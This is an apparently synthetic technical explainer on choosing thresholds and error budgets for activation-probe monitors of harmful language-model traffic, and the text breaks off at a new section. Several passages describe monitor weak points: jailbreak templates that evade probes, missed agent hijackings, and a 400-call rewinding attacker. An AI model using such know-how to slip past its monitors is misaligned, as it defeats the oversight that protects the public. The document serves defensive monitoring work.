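# Setting asymmetric error budgets for internal harmful-content monitors

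## Probe monitors and the two errors they make

A harmful-content monitor checks a language model's traffic and intervenes when a user appears to be getting help with something dangerous, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. It can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless exchange (a user's input and the model's response) that the monitor flags, and a miss is a harmful exchange that it fails to flag. No monitor now in use avoids both errors, so its operator has to decide how much of each to accept. That decision is the error budget. It is asymmetric when one error does more harm than the other, as is usually the case here. A chemistry student who gets a needless refusal loses some time, while a missed request for help with a nerve agent could contribute to deaths.

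Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, both build such monitors around probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how likely an exchange is to be harmful. The monitor is the whole detection system, which may combine a probe with an external classifier, a separate language model that classifies the text of the exchange.

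### From activations to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The model already computes these activations to predict the next token, and a probe reuses them.

The simplest probe is linear. Write x_t for the activations at token t. The probe multiplies each number in x_t by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

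z_t = w · x_t + b

Training chooses w and b so that z_t tends to be high on harmful text and low on harmless text. A logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The formula does not guarantee that this value matches the actual probability of harm, so the share of exchanges scoring 0.9 that are harmful may not be 90%.

This gives one score per token, but an operator needs one verdict per exchange, so the probe has to combine the scores. It can take their mean, their maximum or a moving average. The choice can change the verdict. Suppose that every token in a 16-token passage scores −2 except for one, the name of a toxic chemical, which scores 6, and that the monitor flags anything above 3. The maximum is 6, so a probe that uses the maximum flags the passage. The mean is −1.5, so a probe that uses the mean does not. An exponential moving average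 that adds half of each new score to half of the previous average rises from −2 to 2 at the chemical's name, which is also too low to flag. A second such token immediately afterwards would raise the average to 4, and the probe would flag the passage.

Such isolated spikes do occur. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) documents probes that work largely as keyword detectors and flag harmless text, including a discussion of strategy inside a game, because of a few alarming words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards against these spikes by training a linear probe on averages over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that only sustained evidence counts. In use, the probe switches to the exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The probe scores the response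 as the model writes it, and one flag at any point stops everything after it, so the score of an exchange is in effect the highest value the running average reaches.

A plain mean has the opposite weakness, because a long harmless text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. A request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt gets one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both effects on requests about cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and also tested the probe on very long ones, which they made by placing harmful or harmless requests inside whole code repositories.

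| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, very long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Highest single token for each attention head | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

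(The attention head in the last two rows is a learned rule for how much each token should count.) On short prompts the four probes perform fairly similarly. On long ones the mean probe misses almost every attack, while the moving-average probe catches almost every attack but also stops more than one harmless prompt in eight. The harmless long prompts were built from the same coding requests as the short ones but had more surrounding text, which gave more chances for some stretch of tokens to score high by accident. The windowed attention probe avoids most of this problem, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose it for further work.

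The last step is to compare the aggregated score with a threshold, usually written τ. If the score exceeds τ, the monitor flags the exchange, and the system blocks the response, escalates the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute, or routes the request to a less capable model.

Operators like probes because they need little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the operations needed to run a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. At one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, operations per token. A small external classifier of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The ratio depends on the size of the classifier used for comparison. Kramár and colleagues put the saving at more than 10,000 times, and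 McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put it at about a million. With this little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, got detection comparable to that of a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

A second advantage of probes is that they tend to make different mistakes from text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that the two methods' errors are uncorrelated. Cunningham and colleagues report a weaker result, that on attempted attacks their probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Either result is a reason to combine probes with text classifiers.

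### Two error rates and one threshold

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses, and the detection rate is 1 − FNR. The two rates have different denominators, so equal rates can produce very different numbers of mistakes. If harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one, an FPR of 1% produces ten thousand times as many mistakes as an FNR of 1%.

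For a given probe, the threshold τ determines both the FPR and the FNR. When τ is above every score, the monitor flags nothing, so the FPR is zero and the FNR is 100%. As τ falls, the monitor catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones, until it flags everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every value of τ. A probe that scored exchanges at random would trace the diagonal, and a better probe's curve bends towards the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, so improving the curve takes a better probe or better training data.

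*Before the Last Token* (2026) gives a case in which moving the threshold does not help much. Its probes, which score only the final token of the prompt, detected between 96% and 100% of plainly worded harmful requests from two standard test sets. They missed a substantial fraction of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, which are stock prompts for getting around safeguards. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed requests, but the probes were already flagging harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects and would then flag more of them.

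Researchers often summarize the whole curve as the area under it (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a probe ranks exchanges but a poor guide to an error budget, because it averages over all false-positive rates, and a monitor that blocks real users can tolerate only very low ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do significant harm. Their best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. They conclude that neither could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

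Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the same gap in several settings. On McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, a monitor that combined a probe with text features reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of the high-stakes inputs at a threshold chosen on separate data to keep false alarms under 5%. Part of the shortfall reflects a cautious threshold set on a small calibration sample, since the realised false-alarm rate was 0.66%. The gap was wider on AgentDojo, a test in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an AI agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful hijacking.

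### Rare harm and the meaning of a flag

A reviewer looking at a flagged exchange needs to know how likely it is to be harmful. This probability is the precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. It depends on both error rates and also on the prevalence π, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Take one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, so that π is 0.01%. Let the monitor detect 90% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which comes to about 1,000. The 90 true flags sit in a pile of about 1,090, and the precision is about 8%. More than nine flags in ten are false alarms, from a monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless traffic. In general,

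precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting the FPR tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 47% even if detection did not improve. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.001%.

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before there were language models to monitor. Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors a network for break-ins, because break-ins are such a small share of the events it checks. Under assumptions he considered reasonable, a useful system needed a false-alarm rate on the order of 1 in 100,000. The title of the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), refers to the mistake of judging an alarm by the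 quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the detected event is.

Published test results can lead to the same mistake, since researchers usually build test sets with plenty of harmful examples. McKenzie and colleagues used a balanced set, half high-stakes and half not. On such a set, a probe with 43% detection at 1% FPR has a precision of about 98%. The same probe at the same threshold has a precision of about 0.4% on traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is a true case.

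A monitor with low precision can still be acceptable if a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, because a thousand false alarms per million exchanges then use little computing time. The same number may be intolerable if each flag cuts off a user or opens an investigation.

### What a percentage counts

An error budget of "0.05% false alarms" is incomplete without a unit and a population. The unit might be a token, an exchange, a session, a user or a month of use, and the same monitor has a different false-alarm rate for each.

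If a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 harmless exchanges will contain at least one false alarm. Over 1,000 exchanges, the figure is about 39%. Gao gives the general rule that if each of n independent opportunities has a false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rate of 5% per opportunity becomes 22.6% over five opportunities, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Twenty opportunities is not a large number for an AI agent that calls a model many times during one task.

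Real errors are seldom independent. A toxicologist asks about poisons all day, so whatever sets off the probe in one question is likely to be in the next. Gao notes that, without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one error in the whole unit can lie anywhere from p to np (or to 100%, if np is larger than that). For the 100-exchange session, that range is 0.05% to 5%.

Where a monitor falls in that range determines which users bear the errors. If 1,000 users each have 100 harmless exchanges, an average FPR of 0.05% produces about 50 false alarms. If the errors are independent, about 49 users see at least one, and almost none of them sees more than two. The average is the same if the rate is 5% for ten users and zero for the other 990, but then those ten get about five false alarms each, and almost none of them gets through 100 exchanges without one. The second monitor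 looks better when counted by session, because it raises false alarms in 1% of sessions rather than 4.9%, but it is close to unusable for the people in that 1%. Averages hide such differences in practice too. In Gao's agent tests, one text-based monitor had a pooled FPR of 2.67% but a rate of 14.29% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

Repetition also compounds misses, which favours an attacker who needs only one answer and can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being missed, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one miss. Even at a 1% miss rate, 400 attempts give a 98% chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an internal test in which an attacking model gets 400 calls to the guarded one. The attacker learns when the monitor has blocked a call, and it can rewind the conversation to try another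 route.

Independence is a rough assumption here as well, and it can err in either direction. Sending the same request 400 times may amount to little more than one attempt, since the probe will score the copies much alike. An attacker who learns from each block can do better than blind repetition. But some plans need several unflagged answers in a row. At a miss rate of 10%, a plan that needs three, with no second tries, succeeds one time in a thousand. A persistent attacker also leaves a trail of flags. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) states the goal of making any remaining universal jailbreak (a single technique that works on many requests) slow and costly enough for the company to catch it before anyone uses it at scale.

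Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which hired testers attack the system, found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system. They count an attack strategy as a high-risk vulnerability only if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A strategy that extracted two answers would not count, even though it would include two misses. The resulting rate of 0.005 per thousand queries is therefore not an FNR, though it is useful for comparing systems.

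The population on which a rate is measured matters as much as the unit. Anthropic's researchers set two earlier monitors, both made of external classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In their first week on production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The researchers' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although all of them had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested harder cases by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Its main probes, at thresholds carried over from other data, blocked most of the legitimate requests. Its reference probes blocked fewer, between 9 and 18 out of 70. The paper shows that a low rate on one harmless benchmark may not carry over to people who work on sensitive subjects.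 It does not claim to estimate the FPR on ordinary traffic, which a collection of deliberate near-misses cannot do.

Someone also has to decide which exchanges are harmless. The *System Card* defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic intends the classifier to block as a precaution. Blocking a student's harmless question in that margin is a false positive under the definition used here, which depends only on whether the exchange was harmless, but not under Anthropic's. Both definitions are legitimate, but they can give very different false positive rates for the same monitor.

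A similar ambiguity hangs over the most widely quoted number in this field. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, harmful and harmless together:

flag rate = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR

The flag rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since it needs no labels. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final monitor on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-Generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), a summary of the same work for general readers, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR.

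Mistaking the flag rate for the FPR causes little error when harm is rare. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges. If 90 of them were correct, as in the example above, the FPR would be 0.041%. The two rates differ much more when the monitor's target is common. If 1% of traffic is in the target category and the monitor detects 90% of it, an FPR of 0.1% produces a flag rate of about 1%, and nine-tenths of the flags are correct.

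Claude Fable 5 is closer to this second situation. Anthropic says that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the older monitor's 0.05%, which counts queries rather than sessions. A rate of 0.05% per exchange would by itself reach 4.9% of sessions that were 100 exchanges long. The older monitor also covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the Fable 5 classifiers cover cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Converting either figure into the other would require knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the flagged ones were harmless.

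## Capping one error rate: the Neyman–Pearson rule

One way to write an error budget is to put a ceiling on one error rate and then make the other as low as possible. If the ceiling is on false alarms, the operator's problem is to

minimise FNR subject to FPR ≤ α,

where α is the cap, for example 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson problem, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved it in 1933 while developing the theory of hypothesis tests.

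A cap is attractive because nobody has to weigh the two errors against each other. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, note that the weights are often unknown and that it can be "difficult or immoral" to assign them. A cap does imply relative weights once the prevalence of harmful exchanges is known, but people can agree that a monitor should stop no more than one harmless exchange in a thousand without agreeing on how many needless refusals are as bad as one missed request for help with a nerve agent.

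### The best rule under a cap

Let x stand for whatever the monitor observes about an exchange, either the probe's score or the activations themselves. Write f₀(x) for how common x is among harmless exchanges and f₁(x) for how common it is among harmful ones (both are probability densities). The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is how many times more common x is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the fewest misses flags an exchange when

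f₁(x)/f₀(x) > c,

where c is the constant that makes the FPR exactly α.

Flagging a given x raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to f₀(x) and the detection rate in proportion to f₁(x). The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is therefore the detection gained per unit of false alarm, so the best plan is to flag the values of x with the highest ratios first and go down the list until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

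The proof is short. Let φ*(x) equal 1 where this rule flags and 0 where it does not, and let φ(x) be any other rule with an FPR of at most α. The product

[φ*(x) − φ(x)] × [f₁(x) − c f₀(x)]

is never negative. Where the likelihood ratio is above c, the second bracket is positive and φ* is 1, so the first bracket is at least zero. Where the ratio is below c, the second bracket is negative and φ* is 0, so the first bracket is at most zero. Adding up the product over all x gives

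(detection rate of φ* − detection rate of φ) − c(α − FPR of φ) ≥ 0.

Since the FPR of φ is at most α, the quantity after the minus sign is zero or more, and φ* must detect at least as much as φ. (If many exchanges share the same ratio, there may be no c that gives exactly α. The best rule then flags a random fraction of the exchanges at the boundary.)

The lemma justifies a threshold on a probe's score as long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score. But if harmful scores were much more spread out than harmless ones, both very low and very high scores would be signs of harm, and the best rule would flag both.

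*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) derives the rule for two classes that follow normal distributions with different means but the same variances and correlations. In that case the best rule is linear, like the simplest probe. The cap affects only the threshold, not the weights, so an operator could tighten the cap without retraining. Real activations may not follow this model, and when they don't, a different kind of probe may do better under the same cap.

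### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores on harmful exchanges follow N(3,1). The likelihood ratio at score x is e^(3x − 4.5), which rises with x, so a threshold on the score is optimal. If the false-alarm rate is capped at α, the threshold is the score that a fraction α of harmless exchanges exceed. The miss rate is the fraction of harmful exchanges that score below it.

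| Cap on FPR | Threshold | Misses | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 9% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 118 |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 61% | 215 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 76% | 778 |

This probe's AUROC of about 98% looks excellent, but under a 0.1% cap the probe misses more than half of harmful exchanges. McKenzie et al. and Gao found the same kind of gap in real monitors, and this example shows that it can arise without any fault in the data or the threshold.

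The last column is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. Raising a 0.1% cap by 0.01 percentage points would raise detection by about 118 times as much, or 1.2 points. The same increase to a 1% cap would add only about 0.12 points, so even small changes to a very tight cap are worth debating.

This calculation doesn't use prevalence, because f₀ and f₁ each describe one class on its own. A rule that minimises the total number of mistakes does depend on prevalence. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, that rule would put the threshold at 1.5 and flag 6.7% of harmless exchanges. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it would put the threshold at 4.57 and miss 94% of harmful exchanges, because they would be so rare that missing them would add little to the total.

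Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, use this property to classify posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. They wanted to find posts about real strikes, but censors had deleted an unknown share of them, so the class proportions in the data were wrong. They show that the best capped rule stays the same if the deletions within each class are random. Five standard methods that minimised total error missed 67% to 100% of the posts about real strikes, while versions with a 20% cap on misses missed 15% to 20%. A monitor's developer has a similar problem, because the share of harmful exchanges in a training set usually reflects how the developer collected them rather than how common they are in traffic.

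### Which error to cap

The lemma also allows a cap on misses instead of false alarms. In this literature, "type I error" means whichever error the user most wants to limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses the term in cancer diagnosis for telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy, which is a miss. In the spam filter that Feng and colleagues describe, the more serious error is treating a real email as spam, which is a false alarm. The same methods can cap either error if the user swaps the two classes. In the example above, capping misses at 1% would produce 25% false alarms, and capping them at 0.1% would produce 54%.

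One reason to cap false alarms is that an operator may be unable to keep a monitor running if it stops too many ordinary users. Anthropic says its first generation of classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which frustrated users. Cunningham and colleagues write that the added refusals and a 23% increase in computing cost limited how widely the company could deploy the system. A cap on false alarms is also easier to verify than a cap on missed harmful exchanges, because harmless exchanges are plentiful and most harmless users are not trying to change their scores. Harmful exchanges are rare, and attackers look for methods that were not in the last test set.

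A cap on false alarms puts no limit on misses. The monitor in the example stays within a 0.05% budget while missing 61% of harmful exchanges. If a single miss could contribute to many deaths, an operator might reasonably start from the highest miss rate it can accept and then see how many false alarms result. This is most practical when false alarms have minor consequences, as when a flag only sends the exchange to another classifier.

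Cunningham and colleagues used both approaches in an earlier system they tested, a cascade of two external classifiers. The first classifier used less compute and passed suspicious exchanges to the second. Flags from the second stage led to refusals, so the researchers set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. In their final system, a probe replaced the first classifier and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The researchers state no statistical guarantee for either threshold, and "the vast majority" is not a numerical cap. Kramár and colleagues set no caps and chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors.

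Capping both error rates with one threshold requires a much better probe. To keep both at 1% in the two-normal example, the means would have to be 4.65 standard deviations apart instead of 3. An operator with the weaker probe can instead leave the middle scores undecided. If the monitor clears every exchange that scores below 0.67 and flags every one above 2.33, it flags 1% of harmless exchanges and clears 1% of harmful ones. The 24% of each class that scores in between goes to a second classifier or a person. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives a method for setting such thresholds from data that caps both error rates among the cases the classifier decides.

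An operator with no particular cap in mind would do well to look at the tradeoff between the two error rates before choosing one. Tong, Feng and Li propose a version of the ROC curve that shows a range for the other error rate at each cap the data can support. They apply it to 6,365 records used to forecast state-led mass killings, of which only 60 preceded a mass killing. For the best of three classifiers, limiting the false alarm rate to about 40% meant accepting a cap of about 20% on the rate of missed mass killings.

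### Why matching the cap on a sample fails

The lemma assumes that the operator knows the distribution of harmless scores. In practice the operator has only a sample, and the obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a share α of the harmless exchanges in it.

Tong, Feng and Li tested this in a simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 scores each, with about half the scores in each dataset drawn from N(0,1) and half from N(2,1). For each dataset, they set the threshold so that the observed error rate met a 5% cap. The true error rate exceeded 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

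At the threshold where the true FPR is exactly α, about half of samples will, by chance, show an FPR below α. An operator with such a sample will lower the threshold until the sample's FPR reaches α, which pushes the true FPR over the cap. With a larger sample, overshoots are typically smaller but not much less frequent.

With small samples the overshoot can be large. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports calibrating a detector for hidden marks in AI-generated output to a 5% FPR, repeated on 20 random splits of the data into parts of 200 and 800. The measured FPR ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Setting the threshold with 200 harmless examples would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by chance alone, and measuring the FPR on a finite test set adds some more.

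Complicated classifiers can exceed an error cap even when their overall accuracy is high. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, study chemical screening, where the error to cap is calling a harmful compound safe. They report that leading neural networks for this kind of data could exceed the intended error rate in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments. They attribute this to unstable scores when samples are small and one class is scarce.

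### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li propose leaving a margin and calculating how large it must be. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. For a monitor with a cap on false alarms, the method works as follows.

1. Set aside n harmless exchanges and train the probe on the rest of the data.
2. Score the held-out exchanges and sort the scores from lowest to highest, t₍₁₎ ≤ t₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ t₍ₙ₎. Statisticians call these the order statistics, and each one is a candidate threshold.
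3. Choose a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the true FPR will turn out to be above α. A common choice is 5%.
4. For each rank k, calculate a bound v(k) on the chance that a threshold at t₍ₖ₎ breaks the cap.
5. Use the lowest rank for which v(k) ≤ δ. Lower ranks would catch more harmful exchanges, but they carry too much risk of breaking the cap.

The bound follows from counting. Consider again the threshold at which the true FPR is exactly α. A threshold at t₍ₖ₎ breaks the cap only if t₍ₖ₎ lies below that point, which means that at least k of the n held-out scores lie below it. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

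v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If no two scores can be equal, v(k) is the exact probability and not just a bound. The formula contains nothing about the shape of the scores or the quality of the probe. A bad probe gets the same guarantee on false alarms as a good one and pays for it in misses.

The same condition can be stated in terms of false alarms. A threshold at t₍ₖ₎ produces n − k false alarms on the held-out exchanges. The algorithm accepts this threshold only if a monitor with a true FPR of α would produce n − k or fewer false alarms at most 5% of the time.

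With 8,283 held-out harmless exchanges and a cap of 0.1%, the naive rule permits 8 false alarms, because 8 in 8,283 is just under the cap. But a monitor with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% would produce 8 or fewer about 55% of the time, so observing 8 is no evidence that the cap holds. It would produce 4 or fewer about 8.5% of the time and 3 or fewer about 3.5% of the time. At a tolerance of 5%, the guarantee therefore permits at most 3 false alarms.

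A tolerance δ of 5% means that if many operators each drew a sample and followed the procedure, no more than about one in twenty would end up with a threshold whose true FPR is above the cap. It does not mean that the FPR will be above the cap on 5% of days or for 5% of users, because a fixed threshold has only one true FPR on a given population.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

The most cautious threshold available is the highest held-out score, t₍ₙ₎, which permits no false alarms on the sample. It breaks the cap with probability (1 − α)^n. If even that is more than δ, no threshold from the sample can provide the guarantee. The sample must therefore satisfy (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

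n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At δ = 5%, this comes to 299 harmless exchanges for a 1% cap, 2,995 for a 0.1% cap and 5,990 for a 0.05% cap. For small caps, the number needed is close to 3/α. It would take about 300,000 harmless examples to guarantee the false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson thought necessary for intrusion detection.

The minimum sample size is enough for the guarantee, but a larger sample lets the monitor catch more harmful content. The table shows the gain for a 0.1% cap at a 5% tolerance. The fourth column is the true FPR of the algorithm's threshold, averaged over repeated samples, and the last is the miss rate at that FPR in the two-normal example.

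| Held-out harmless exchanges | False alarms, naive rule | False alarms, umbrella algorithm | Average FPR | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 0 | 0.033% | 66% |
| 8,283 | 8 | 3 | 0.048% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.084% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 54% |

An operator who knew the distribution exactly would miss 54% of harmful exchanges. The safety margin raises that miss rate by about eight percentage points with 8,283 harmless examples and by about two with 100,000. Harmless exchanges are easy to collect, so the guarantee should rarely raise a large operator's miss rate by much.

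A cap on misses is harder to support because the held-out examples must be harmful ones. A 1% cap needs 299 of them. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a developer would have to find every harmful exchange in about three million to get that many. Developers therefore rely on red-teaming and synthetic attacks, so the guarantee covers only the kinds of attacks they collected.

Tong, Xia and colleagues offer a method for samples below the minimum size. Their example is a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class to protect, when the umbrella algorithm would need 59 held-out patients for a 5% cap. They assume that both classes follow normal distributions with a common covariance, and calculate the threshold from estimated means and variances. This carries considerable risk for a monitor with a very tight cap, because the threshold would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution in a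 region where the sample contains few scores or none.

The guarantee also requires that the held-out exchanges play no part in building the probe. Kramár and colleagues train each probe design from 100 random starting points and keep the version that does best on validation data. This is a sensible way to find a good probe, but an operator who wanted the umbrella guarantee would need fresh harmless exchanges to set the threshold, because the chosen probe's low false-alarm rate may be partly due to luck on the validation set. The exchanges must also be independent of one another. Eight thousand exchanges from a few dozen users carry much less information than the same number from different users.

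Finally, the sample must come from the same population as future traffic, and often it doesn't. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages in LMSYS, another collection of chats.

### Mislabelled examples

The algorithm treats the labels on the held-out exchanges as correct, but labels for harmful content come from tired reviewers or other models, and some are wrong. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that wrong labels usually make the cap too strict.

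If a few harmful exchanges slip into the "harmless" sample, many of them get high scores and look like false alarms, so the algorithm raises the threshold to exclude them. Yao and colleagues give an example in which scores follow N(0,1) for the first class and N(2,1) for the second, and 15% of the examples labeled as the first class belong to the second. A threshold of 2.52 gives an apparent error rate of 5%, but the true rate is only about 0.6%. The other error rate is about 70%, compared with 36% at a threshold where the true rate is 5%.

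Under a very tight cap, far fewer mislabeled examples are enough to push the threshold too high. In the N(0,1) and N(3,1) example with a 0.1% cap, suppose that one in every thousand "harmless" exchanges is really harmful. Even with an unlimited sample, setting the threshold to flag 0.1% of those exchanges would give a true FPR of about 0.06% and raise misses from 54% to about 60%. If five in every thousand were really harmful, the true FPR would be about 0.005% and the monitor would miss about 81%. Random chat traffic probably contains too few harmful exchanges to cause this problem, but a sample of virology or hacking questions may contain enough. An operator should therefore recheck the labels on the highest-scoring "harmless" examples before raising a threshold because of them.

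The correction that Yao and colleagues propose is to estimate how much of the apparent error rate comes from wrong labels and to subtract it. Let m₀ be the share of examples labelled harmless that really are harmless, and m₁ the share of examples labelled harmful that are in fact harmless. At a threshold c, the apparent FPR exceeds the true one by

D(c) = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × [F̃₀(c) − F̃₁(c)],

where F̃₀(c) and F̃₁(c) are the shares of the two labelled groups that score at or below c. The operator can measure both shares from the noisy data. In the example above, D is about 4.4 points at the threshold of 2.52, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent 5%. The corrected algorithm then picks a lower threshold than the original one would, while still controlling the true error rate with high probability.

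But m₀ and m₁ are seldom known. Estimating them from the data did not preserve the guarantee in the researchers' tests, even when the estimates were right on average, because any estimate that overstates the noise lowers the threshold too far. The method therefore needs figures that are certain to understate the noise, which Yao and colleagues expect experts to supply. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) instead estimates the probability that each example truly belongs to the capped class and counts each apparent error in proportion to that probability.

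Yao and colleagues' correction also assumes that labeling errors are random within each class, but reviewers are more likely to err on borderline cases. If the probe gives low scores to the harmful exchanges that reviewers mislabel as harmless, those exchanges will distort the threshold less than the formula predicts. A full correction would then push the true FPR above the cap.

### Comparison with conformal risk control

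Conformal risk control, a newer family of methods, also sets thresholds from held-out examples without assuming a distribution for the scores. Its basic form gives a weaker guarantee because it keeps the FPR at or below α only on average over repeated calibrations, whereas the umbrella algorithm limits the chance that a given calibration produces an FPR above α.

When the false-alarm rate is capped at α, the conformal rule permits m false alarms among n held-out harmless exchanges if (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 8,283 exchanges and a 0.1% cap, it permits 7, compared with 8 for the naive rule and 3 for the umbrella algorithm. Under the conformal rule, the true FPR averages 0.097% but has about a 41% chance of exceeding 0.1%. The rule needs at least 999 examples for a 0.1% cap, while the umbrella algorithm needs 2,995.

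Liu and colleagues argue that controlling the error rate only on average is the wrong standard when errors are very unequal, since it can leave about a 50% chance of exceeding the cap. This objection is strongest for an operator who calibrates a monitor once and uses it for months. If an operator recalibrates every week on fresh traffic, an unrepresentative calibration sample affects only that week's threshold, so the operator may prefer the extra detection that the conformal rule allows.

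## Weighing a miss against a false alarm: cost-sensitive thresholds

Instead of capping one error rate, an operator can set a cost ratio, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Every cap also implies a cost ratio, so this calculation is useful even to an operator who prefers caps.

### The rule

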